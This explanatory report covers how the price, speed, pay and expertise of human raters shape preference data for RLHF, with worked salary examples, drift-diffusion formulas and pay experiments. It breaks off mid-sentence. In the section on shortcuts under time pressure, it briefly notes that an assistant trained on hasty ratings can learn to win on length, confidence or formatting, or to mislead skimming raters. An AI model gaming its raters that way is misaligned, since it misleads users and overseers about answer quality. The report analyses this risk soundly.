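# How the cost and delay of human feedback affect the ratings used to train AI

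## How human ratings are collected and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' answers. A language model trained only on large amounts of text continues whatever a user types and does little else. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts such a model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it returns George W. Bush's name followed by a jumble of other names, dates and scraps of web page. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences.

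Part of that further training uses human ratings. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can reward correct answers automatically. No program can check for tact or good advice, so developers ask people, who have to be paid or persuaded and who take time to answer. Developers therefore draw on several sources, from specialists who spend an hour on one judgment to users who click a thumbs-up. The choice of source affects both the errors in the ratings and whose opinions they reflect.

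### One prompt, from answer to training

Suppose a user who earns £30,000 gets a 10% rise and then a 10% cut, and asks what she earns now. The assistant produces two answers. Answer A gives £29,700 and explains in one line that the cut takes 10% off £33,000. Answer B says warmly, over three paragraphs, that the rise and the cut cancel out, leaving her at £30,000.

In a comparison, a rater (anyone whose judgment of an AI output the developer records) sees two answers side by side and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an early one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, with an eight-step scale from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. For training, Anthropic's researchers reduced each rating to a winner and a loser. A comparison doesn't show whether the winner is good, since both answers may be wrong.

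The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The usual way to connect these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a statistical paper of 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) stress in *RLHF Deciphered* that the formula assumes some hidden scale of quality governs people's choices.

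Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the model gave A a probability of 0.73, so this penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. The gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the gap between the two scores, equals in size the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater didn't choose. A careless vote for B therefore narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.73, almost three times the 0.27 with which a sound vote for A widens it.

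Over many votes, the pushes balance when the share of raters predicted to choose A matches the share who do. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the gap stays at 1. If hurried raters choose A only 60 times in 100, the gap shrinks to about 0.4. If most of them choose B, the gap turns negative, and the reward model scores B, the wrong answer, higher. Developers rarely collect 100 votes on one pair. In an influential 2020 experiment on summarizing text, Stiennon and colleagues collected about one rating per summary, according to *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023). The pushes instead balance across thousands of similar pairs.

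In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them, so raters don't have to read any of them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. The assistant's probabilities then define an implicit reward, so mistaken comparisons still affect the assistant.

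### The feedback channels

A feedback channel is a way for a developer to collect ratings. Public figures on price and speed are patchy, and most come from research projects. AI companies publish little about what they pay.

Managed contractors are people whom a developer hires and trains for the task. The best-documented case is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built openly available reward models. Its team had fewer than 20 trained annotators and produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for roughly nine months. Some of the paper's authors rated without pay, which may help explain why the comparisons cost well below the $1 to $10 or more that Lambert gives for a piece of human preference data in 2026. Lambert also describes a smaller commercial contract, worth about $500,000 and delivered weekly over six weeks. At his prices, that would buy roughly 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons.

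Crowd workers pick up short tasks on an online platform. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers on the platform Prolific labeled 5,000 TikTok comments for a study of hate speech, at £9 an hour. Their wages covered 26 hours of work, or about 19 seconds per comment. But reading a comment is much lighter work than comparing two answers. The nearest figure for preference data comes from *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which divides the labor bill of a 2022 project by the number of samples to estimate what a similar collection would cost. That estimate is old because it relies on the 2022 bill.

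*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, used ratings at the expensive end of the range. People from the relevant occupation compared finished documents without knowing who or what had produced them. These comparisons were used for evaluation, not training, but they indicate how long an expert needs to judge substantial work.

Ordinary users rate answers in two ways. A few click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a programming assistant for nine weeks and found clicks on about 200 of 36,000 turns. Many more users write a second message, which often shows what they thought of the answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) counts a message as feedback if the user repeats a request, corrects a mistake, asks "Are you sure?" or says thanks. A follow-up can also identify what was wrong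 with the answer. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user demands a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The method then recalculates how probable each word of the old answer would have been given the complaint. If a word's probability falls, the method trains the model to use that word less in such an answer.

Researchers still disagree about how much such messages improve an assistant. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the content of follow-ups from two large collections of conversations and got better results on short test questions, but not on longer and more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains over strong baselines, though it used a fixed set of conversations rather than a live service. Cursor, a company that makes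 a programming tool, describes a live system in *real time rl for composer* that turns users' interactions into rewards and produces a new version of the model every five hours.

Public comparison sites such as Arena show visitors two models' answers and ask them to vote, with a tie as one option. Discussion panels, in which raters discuss a comparison before deciding, are the least documented method. The closest evidence comes from the summarization experiment, where some researchers discussed their comparisons with each other.

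| Channel | Price per rating | Time per rating | Who takes part | How soon training can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed contractors | $0.10–0.70 (*Skywork-Reward-V2*); $1 to over $10 for human preference data in general (Lambert) | 10 seconds to 5 minutes (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | Small trained teams | Weekly batches over about six weeks (Lambert) |
| Crowd workers | $0.08 for a short comment (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*); $1.30–1.55 for preference data, from 2022 costs (*Human or Synthetic?*) | About 19 seconds for a short comment; unknown for comparisons | People registered on a work platform | Unknown |
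| Experts | Unknown | Over an hour (*GDPval*) | Members of the relevant occupation | Unknown |
| Thumbs buttons | No fee to the user; developer's running cost unknown | One click; seconds unknown | The few users who click: 0.6% of turns (*Reading Between the Lines*) | Unknown |
| Votes on public comparison sites | Unknown | Unknown | Visitors to the site | Unknown |
| Users' follow-up messages | No fee to the user; cost of extracting the verdict unknown | None beyond the conversation itself | Users who write again: about 67% of conversations (*Reading Between the Lines*) | Hours, for user interactions generally (Cursor) |
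| Discussion panels | Unknown | Unknown | Researchers, in the one documented case | Unknown |

The 67% figure is an upper limit because it includes every conversation with a second message, and many second messages are just the next question.

### Money, effort and waiting

"Cost" here covers the developer's money, the rater's effort (reading, checking and deciding), and the time from the assistant's answer until a rating of it can enter training. These can vary independently.

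A thumbs button costs the developer little and takes a single click, but most users don't use it. Students in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), a study of an English-writing tool, rated about 3% of the comments they viewed. When developers don't pay for ratings, users get no compensation for even this small effort.

Effort also varies widely between tasks that look the same. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took 56 to 57 seconds on average to record a judgment, and about six minutes when they also talked through their reasons afterwards. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds just to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. Marking the good and bad passages added only 9% to that time, probably because they had already read the answers closely.

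No comparison in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project took longer than five minutes, but the collection lasted nine months. Buyers of ratings in mathematics or programming must book raters weeks ahead, according to Lambert, and ratings are most useful when the answers come from the current family of models, so a late batch can lose much of its value.

### Accuracy, representativeness, noise and bias

In this report, a rating is wrong if it differs from careful judgment, which is the verdict a competent rater reaches with ample time and the relevant facts. For the salary question, that verdict is that Answer A is better.

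Accuracy is the share of ratings that match careful judgment. If 60 raters in 100 choose A, their ratings are 60% accurate.

Representativeness is how closely the people and occasions behind the ratings match those the system will serve. If 100 accountants rate the salary answers, all 100 may choose A. But if they are then asked how much of the calculation an answer should show, they may prefer a single line where most users would want each step. Their ratings on this second question would not represent those users, even though the accountants' arithmetic is faultless.

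Noise is error that differs from rater to rater. For example, one rater might misread the question and another might click the wrong button. Taking a majority vote among more raters reduces this error. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing the right answer, the majority is right 78% of the time with three raters and 90% of the time with nine.

Bias is error that many raters share. Suppose most people wrongly assume that a 10% rise and a 10% cut cancel out, so each rater has only a 40% chance of choosing the correct answer, A. The majority of three raters is right 35% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 27% of the time. Adding raters makes the result less accurate, even though it looks more convincing.

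Developers can detect noise far more easily than bias, because noise appears as disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes models that give each rater a reliability parameter. In the simplest version, this parameter multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, a rater with a parameter of 1 would choose A 73% of the time, while a rater with a parameter of one half would choose it 62% of the time. This accounts for raters who apply the common scale inconsistently. But if nearly all raters make the same mistake, it becomes part of the common scale, and the raters who make it appear reliable.

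Some disagreement between labelers reflects real differences in judgment rather than noise. Gooding and colleagues report that labelers in the summarization experiment agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that taking the most common verdict of three labelers raised this only to 77%. Some of those comparisons were close calls on which careful people differ. The Bradley-Terry formula produces the same small difference in scores whether the two responses were close in quality, the labelers were careless, or the labelers were split between two firm but opposite preferences.

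The form of the question can also bias ratings. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score answers singly from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs. The two methods gave different results for 58% of pairs, including cases where one produced a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals were rarer. The differences were partly systematic, in that people gave higher single scores to answers dense with information but leaned towards accuracy when comparing two answers. A thumbs button also shows one answer at a time, so it may have the same bias towards dense answers. Lambert suggests, as a rule of thumb, that human ratings are high in noise and low in bias, and that AI-generated ratings are the reverse. This is plausible as a comparison, but "low" is relative, and Lambert himself lists raters' preference for flattery and long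 answers among the biases to watch for.

A source of ratings can do well by one measure and badly by another. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from real users asking their own questions, which paid comparisons often lack. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes such ratings for Claude, found that 73% to 76% were positive in late 2024, but warns that the people who click and the conversations they rate may both differ from ordinary use. A click also does not show that the user checked the response. Experts are better able to catch mistakes in their own field, but their preferences may be far from a layperson's, and in *GDPval* they agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons.

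Discussion raised agreement among the summarization researchers to 95%. In the salary case, the agreement rate would be the same whether the raters agreed because one of them pointed out that 10% of £33,000 is £3,300 or because the others deferred to a confident colleague who wrongly thought the percentages cancel.

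## How accuracy depends on the time a rater takes

More time usually makes a judgment more accurate, but each extra minute helps less than the one before, and some mistakes remain however long the rater takes. Psychologists describe this trade-off with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 as part of a theory of memory. Researchers who study AI training have recently adopted it because it links a rater's choice to the time she needs to make it.

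### The drift-diffusion model

The model treats a comparison as a running tally, which starts at zero when the rater is undecided between Answer A and Answer B. Suppose A is better. As she reads and thinks, the tally drifts towards A at an average rate of v per minute, while random fluctuations of size σ push it up and down. The rate v is high if A is plainly better and close to zero if the answers are nearly equal. She stops and picks A if the tally reaches +a, or B if it reaches −a. The distance a measures her caution, or how much evidence she wants before deciding.

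Two formulas follow, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives for the case σ = 1:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av/\sigma^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{av}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose v = 0.5 and σ = 1, with time in minutes. A rater with a = 1 is right 73% of the time and takes 0.92 minutes on average. If she doubles her caution to a = 2, she is right 88% of the time and takes 3.05 minutes. At a = 3, she is right 95% of the time and takes 5.4 minutes. Her accuracy rises by 15 percentage points with the first two extra minutes but by only 7 with the next two and a half.

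The Bradley-Terry formula also predicts 73% for a gap of 1 between two scores, because the accuracy formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a gap of 2av/σ². A reward model trained on these choices therefore learns a gap that depends on the raters' caution as well as on the difference in quality. The hurried raters' votes on the salary question produced a gap of 0.4. With v still at 0.5, their caution would be a = 0.4, and they would spend less than ten seconds on the decision.

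Those ten seconds don't include reading, because the model counts the time spent taking in the question separately, as "non-decision time". Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that researchers often treat this time as constant when people compare pictures, but that it may vary with the text when they compare language. For two long answers from an AI assistant, non-decision time could be most of the total.

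Suppose the rater has a deadline and, when it arrives, must pick whichever side the tally is on. With the same v and σ, she is right 68% of the time if the deadline is 0.92 minutes and 81% if it is 3.05 minutes. Both figures are lower than when she decides for herself when to stop, though the average time is the same, because the deadline keeps her working on comparisons she has already settled and cuts her off in the middle of others.

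All these figures are for a tally that drifts towards the better answer. If a rater trusts the intuition that a 10% rise and a 10% cut cancel out, her tally will drift towards the wrong one. With v = −0.5, her accuracy is 27% at a = 1 and 12% at a = 2, so being more cautious makes her less accurate. More time helps her only if she uses it to do something new, such as working out 10% of £33,000, which would reverse the drift.

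### Experiments that varied the time

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, recorded how people's answers changed as they got more time. Volunteers gave the probability that a claim was true. Some claims were numerical, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and volunteers judged these without looking anything up. Others were statements by American politicians and journalists, and for these volunteers could search the web.

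For the numerical claims, each person gave a first answer within 15 seconds, then could change it during the next 60 seconds and again during the 180 after that. For the political statements, the three stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds, or eight minutes in total. The project collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people.

The slow answers were more accurate on average than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Many first answers were 50% and then moved towards 0 or 100% as people thought for longer. Confident first answers were less likely to change.

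Much of the added confidence seems to have been unjustified. One prediction method in the study assumed that everyone's slow answer would be correct and fully certain, so its mean squared error is also the error of the slow answers measured against the truth. That error was 0.216 for the numerical claims and 0.242 for the political ones, compared with 0.25 for a person who answered 50% every time.

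The study's design may have limited how much extra time improved accuracy. Volunteers could finish early, so a "slow" answer to a very easy or very difficult question might have taken only 30 seconds. They were also revising their own earlier answers, and people may be reluctant to abandon a guess they have just made. Evans and colleagues mainly blame the tasks. They recommend using ones that need more thought and research, and in which a little extra work gives a slightly better answer.

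The project's main aim was to save money on slow judgments, which can take hours each. To test whether a program could learn to predict these from many fast judgments and a few slow ones, the researchers hid slow judgments from the training data. For the numerical claims, the best method's squared error was 0.098 with all the slow judgments in the training data and 0.112 with only about 3% of them. A program that always predicted 50% scored 0.138, so the best method kept about two thirds of its modest advantage over that program when it had few slow judgments. The advantage was smaller for the political statements, where the best method scored 0.123 with all the slow judgments and 0.127 with few, against 0.137 for always predicting 50%.

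Evans and colleagues describe their dataset as problematic and unlikely to be a good testing ground. Fast and slow answers were similar. Half the volunteers answered no more than about five questions per task, so the researchers couldn't separate differences in skill from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a program to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

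Time made a much larger difference in a reading test. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) collected multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words and gave each one to two groups of crowd workers. Five workers saw the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer. Three or five others read the whole text with no time limit.

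Judging by their bonuses, the timed workers answered about half the questions correctly. The researchers measured untimed accuracy with new workers, and the majority answer of three was correct 93.5% of the time.

The two figures don't fairly measure how time affects one person's accuracy. The second pools three people's answers, and the "correct" answer was itself the majority choice of people who had read the text without a time limit. The question writers also earned bonuses for questions that skimmers would get wrong. In an ordinary comparison of two AI answers, nothing is written to mislead skimmers unless the assistant has learned to do so.

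Pooling the answers of timed workers, who could only skim, did not correct for their errors. On half of the questions in the final set, most of the five timed workers failed to find the right answer. The majority answer from untimed workers was right on 89.1% of those same questions. If the timed workers' errors had been small and independent, the majority answer of five should have been far more accurate than one worker's answer.

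Including bonuses, an untimed answer cost about $0.73 and a timed one about $0.33. Workers could answer 20 questions about a text after reading it once, which kept the cost of untimed answers down. A developer who needs many judgments about one long document can spread the cost of reading in the same way. Most comparisons involve a new pair of answers, though, so the rater has to start reading again.

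A more recent experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), randomly assigned 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision about a civic question. It also varied whether participants had an AI chatbot from the start, only near the end, or not at all. The longer limit substantially improved the essays of people who started without the chatbot, but made little difference for those who had it from the start.

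Although the participants in that experiment did not rate an AI's answers, raters normally read the assistant's answer before thinking about the question themselves, which makes them more like the participants who started with the chatbot. If the result applies to raters, a longer deadline would help most when they first work out their own answer. Participants' assessments of their own thinking also barely differed between conditions, so asking raters whether they had enough time may be a poor way to find out.

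The time raters take is a poor guide to their accuracy when they are doing different tasks. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Some compared two outputs, which took a median of 1.92 minutes, and others scored outputs against a detailed list of criteria, which took a median of 4.73 minutes. The comparisons identified the intended differences in quality more accurately, even though the annotators who scored outputs spent extra time filling in the list.

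### Shortcuts under time pressure

A hurried rater can see at a glance how long an answer is and whether it has headings and bullet points, and can recognize a confident tone after a sentence or two. Checking a calculation takes longer. In the salary case, a rater who takes length as a sign of thoroughness will pick the long, wrong Answer B without noticing the percentages.

When many raters use the same shortcut, it biases their ratings, and an assistant trained on those ratings can learn to give answers that score well under the shortcut instead of answers that satisfy the user.

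*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the ways ratings go wrong, because annotators may fall back on rules of thumb or superficial features. It presents this as a risk, not a measured effect. Zhi and colleagues cite experiments by Gonthier that give the general idea some support. In them, people under time pressure reasoned less well and relied more on rules of thumb. But the experiments used reasoning tasks, and they don't show that haste makes people favor long, confident or neatly formatted answers.

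The effect of an answer's length on its ratings is hard to study even when raters aren't timed. *JudgmentBench* tried to estimate how much of its annotators' preference for the better answers came from length, but warned against treating the estimates as measures of bias. Better answers are often longer because they contain more, so a rater who prefers the longer answer may have judged it properly.

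Other studies have data on time but didn't vary it, so they can't show how people would have judged with more of it. In *HoT* (2025), people had two minutes per question to judge whether an AI's reasoning was correct. Some worked properly through most of the questions and then picked answers at random to finish quickly, so the researchers threw out every answer given in under five seconds. The researchers also recorded a verdict of "incorrect" whenever someone ran out of time. In preference data, that rule could create a bias against correct answers that take a long time to check.

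*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asked judges which of two texts looked like human writing. The fastest quarter of responses, all under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the two texts, while slower judges leaned more clearly towards one of them. This is consistent with haste adding noise, but the judges set their own pace, and the slower ones may have been more interested in the task.

Among these studies, only those by Evans, Pang, Zhi and their colleagues, and the reasoning experiments that Zhi and colleagues cite, set different amounts of time and compared the results. They support the claim that too little time lowers accuracy when the task needs reading or reasoning. None of them measured whether raters under time pressure favor length, tone or formatting, so that part of the argument is plausible but untested in these studies.

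### Why a slow answer may mean a close call

In the drift-diffusion model, a rater who takes longer is not necessarily more accurate. The table gives the accuracy and mean decision time of a hasty rater and a careful rater on three pairs of answers, with σ = 1.

| Difference between the answers | Hasty rater (a = 1) | Careful rater (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight (v = 0.1) | 55% right, 1.00 min | 60% right, 3.95 min |
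| Moderate (v = 0.5) | 73% right, 0.92 min | 88% right, 3.05 min |
| Clear (v = 2) | 98% right, 0.48 min | Over 99.9% right, 1.00 min |

In each row, the slower rater is more accurate because she is more careful, but in each column the slower answers are less accurate because they come from closer calls. A decision time of one minute could therefore come from a careful rater who is almost certain to be right or from a hasty one who is about as accurate as chance.

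In this model, when the pair being compared and the rater's caution both stay the same, her choice and her decision time are statistically independent, so decision time doesn't help predict whether her answer is correct. Her mistakes take as long, on average, as her correct answers.

Close calls also produce unstable ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally difficult, raters with an 80% chance each time of choosing the answer they really preferred would repeat their choices at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Choices that participants had marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when testing their models.

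Raters also work at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the answers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators each rated the same number of pairs of about 500-word stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the ratings of an unusually quick annotator, partly because that person's pace was steady and showed no sign of rushing.

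Practice also has a large effect on how long raters take. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people comparing pairs of social media posts took an average of 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 on the fifteenth. A developer who used response time to measure strength of preference, without accounting for practice, would conclude that the raters' preferences had become much stronger by the end of the session.

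### Measuring how strongly people prefer an answer

Response time can also help measure how strongly a rater prefers the answer she picks, which her vote alone doesn't show. This works if she decides quickly when the difference is clear to her.

The relation follows from the tally. On average the tally gains v per minute, so when the rater stops, it stands on average at v multiplied by her mean time. But she stops only at +a or −a. If we record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average stopping point must also be a multiplied by her mean choice. The two expressions describe the same quantity, so

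$$v \times \text{mean time} = a \times \text{mean signed choice}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{mean signed choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{v}{a}.$$

In the earlier example with a = 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time and B 27%, so the mean signed choice is 0.46. Dividing this by the mean decision time of 0.92 minutes gives 0.5, which is v/a.

Decision times can distinguish groups of raters whose choices are the same. Suppose raters choose A 60% of the time. They might be hasty people judging a moderate difference (v = 0.5, a = 0.4) or careful people judging a slight one (v = 0.1, a = 2). A reward model trained only on the choices learns a gap of 0.4 in both cases, but the hasty group decides in about 9 seconds and the careful group in about 4 minutes. If σ is known, the choices give the product of v and a and the times give their ratio, which is enough to calculate both.

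The ratio v/a alone can mislead. It is 1.25 for the hasty group and 0.05 for the careful one, a factor of 25, although v, the strength of preference, differs only by a factor of 5. The rest of the gap comes from the hasty group's lower caution, a. An analyst who reads v/a as strength of preference has to assume that all raters are equally cautious.

Where that assumption holds, response times help most with one-sided comparisons. With a = 1, raters pick A 98.2% of the time if v = 2 and 99.8% if v = 3. Telling those rates apart would take hundreds of votes, but the difference in mean times, 29 versus 20 seconds, is easier to detect. In simulations built on three real datasets, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that adding response times reduced errors in identifying the option a person liked best. For weak preferences, response times added little but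 did no harm.

Using the ratio in practice requires an average time for each pair, and preference datasets often have only one rating per pair. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train a model to predict the time. Write Y for the choice (+1 or −1), T for the recorded time, t for the predicted time and r for the difference in reward that the model is learning, with a set to 1. The obvious method is to make Y − rt as small as possible, but then any error in t goes straight into r. Their method starts from a rough first estimate of the reward difference, r₀, and minimizes the square of

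$$Y - T r_0 + t\,(r_0 - r).$$

An error in t is now multiplied by the difference between the two reward estimates, which is small if the first estimate was reasonable. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for simple linear reward models, the usual method's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows far more slowly. Their method also did better in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task about preferences between images.

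### A mild majority and an intense minority

Ratings often come from anonymous people who want different things. Suppose 75 raters in 100 mildly prefer Answer A (v = 0.5) and 25 strongly prefer Answer B (v = −2), all with a = 1 and σ = 1. The raters with the mild preference pick A only 73% of the time, while those with the strong preference almost always pick B. Overall, A gets 55% of the votes, even though the average preference is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, which favors B. Collecting more votes would only make A's win more certain.

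Dividing the mean choice by the mean time doesn't fix this, because the result always has the same sign as the mean choice. Here it is about +0.13. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to weight each vote by its own response time so that the average of the weighted votes equals the average preference, whatever the mix of people in the pool. The method works without identifying the raters and needs only one choice from each.

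The weights fall steeply as response time increases. With a = 1, a choice made in 15 seconds has a weight of about 3, one made in 30 seconds about 1, one made in a minute about 0.16, and one made in two minutes almost zero. In the example, the mild raters' votes get an average weight of 1.08 and the intense raters' votes 2.07. The weighted average is −0.125, which is the correct value.

The method estimates a, the distance the tally must travel before a person decides, from the fastest responses in the pool, because the share of extremely quick decisions depends mostly on a and very little on what people prefer. Echenique and colleagues prove that with enough data the estimates of a and of the average preference both converge on the true values.

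The researchers tested the method on simulated raters and on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. On the simulated data, the standard method's error leveled off no matter how many choices it was given, while the new method's error kept shrinking. On the real data, they scored each method by how closely the direction of its estimate matched the average of the individual participants' preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. The standard method was already very close, leveling off at about 0.993 to 0.994, and the new one reached about 0.998.

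The method also depends on a view about fairness. Echenique and colleagues adopt the utilitarian aim of maximizing average satisfaction, under which 25 people who care a great deal can outweigh 75 who care a little. A developer who thinks each person should have one equal vote would want the 55% result. Even a utilitarian must assume that the same speed indicates the same strength of feeling in different people.

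### Response times in real ratings of AI answers

The most direct test on real ratings of AI answers gave poor results for response times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that assumes much less than the drift-diffusion model. It ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group, such as all the comparisons by one rater, and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the rewards of the two answers when the comparison was faster. Grouping by rater prevents a naturally slow rater from distorting the results, because her times are compared only with each other.

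With simulated response times, the method matched the standard one using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared pairs of AI answers, with four ratings for each pair. Training on response times performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that the times were not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset.

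The method worked with a different signal, so the method itself was not the problem. When the researchers ranked comparisons by how much the four raters agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the standard method on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. It also needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the standard method's result. Using the raters' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. Agreement is the most expensive of the three signals to collect because it requires several ratings of the same pair, and response time is the cheapest.

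Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the MultiPref procedure hid the signal. Workers also had to state the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities such as truthfulness, and give reasons, which all added to the recorded time. This explanation is reasonable but untested. A better test would record when the rater first picks an answer, before any further questions, and adjust for her reading time. Echenique and colleagues point out that standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, so few others have been able to check.

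The positive results mostly come from simulated response times or from quick choices about pictures and payments, where there is little to read. Comparing two pages of text is a different task, and the time it takes also depends on interruptions and on the rater's reading speed and conscientiousness.

Careless raters are a particular danger for methods that take a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. *HoT* discarded answers given in under five seconds because some participants had been clicking at random. With a = 1, the weighting formula of Echenique and colleagues gives a five-second answer a weight of about 11, as much as eleven answers that took half a minute each. Random clicks may cancel out on average, but with weights that large they add a lot of noise. A careless rater who always picks the longer answer also adds bias.

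## What pay, working conditions and expertise do to ratings

The people who clicked at random in *HoT* to finish sooner may have been responding sensibly to their pay. A rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison doubles her hourly income by halving the time she spends on each one. A developer who spends more per rating might get more careful work from the same people or attract different people, but might also get a larger number of equally hasty ratings.

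### Experiments on pay

Most of the evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where requesters post short tasks and workers choose among them. In two experiments there in 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra pay didn't motivate them more. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. A quota, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better results at lower cost than a piece rate, which pays for each item.

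Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses can improve the quality of crowdwork. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone earned $0.50. Some workers, chosen at random, also got an unconditional $1 bonus, while others got the $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who were offered no bonus. Many workers missed the conditional bonus, so the average payment was $0.97, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one. Each extra mistake found therefore cost about $0.36 in bonuses when the bonus was conditional and $0.77 when it was unconditional.

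The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, and five cents made almost no difference. Across bonuses of up to $1, each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Workers also did better when the target was to find 25% of the mistakes, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. A target of 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

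Ho and colleagues then tried a $1 bonus for accuracy on other tasks.

| Task | Result without a bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Baseline | 1.3 more mistakes found | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes per minute |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Baseline | More correct answers than under any other pay scheme | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute |
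| Transcribing handwriting | 95.2% accurate | No clear effect | No |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 75.4% accurate | No clear effect | No |

The handwriting was so easy that workers had little room to improve. The speech was hard, but listening for longer didn't help people who couldn't understand the accent. Ho and colleagues advise requesters to run a small trial at a flat rate first, and to consider a bonus only if workers who take longer do better. By that test, a bonus should help with the salary question, because almost anyone who works out 10% of £33,000 will see that Answer A is right. It would do little for a rater who has to check an answer about astrophysics without knowing the subject.

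To explain why even the unconditional dollar improved the proofreading, Ho and colleagues point out that requesters on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work. They suppose that a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that maximizes

$$U(q) = p \cdot \Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b \cdot \Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q),$$

where p is the basic payment, b is the bonus, c(q) is the cost of her effort, and the probabilities are her own guesses. Suppose careful work costs her effort worth $0.45 and careless work $0.10, and she expects the requester to accept careful work 90% of the time and careless work 60% of the time. With basic pay of $0.50 and no bonus, careless work is worth $0.20 to her and careful work nothing, so she rushes. At $1.50, careful work is worth $0.90 and careless work $0.80, so she takes care. If she is sure of payment either way, no increase in basic pay gives her a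 reason to be careful.

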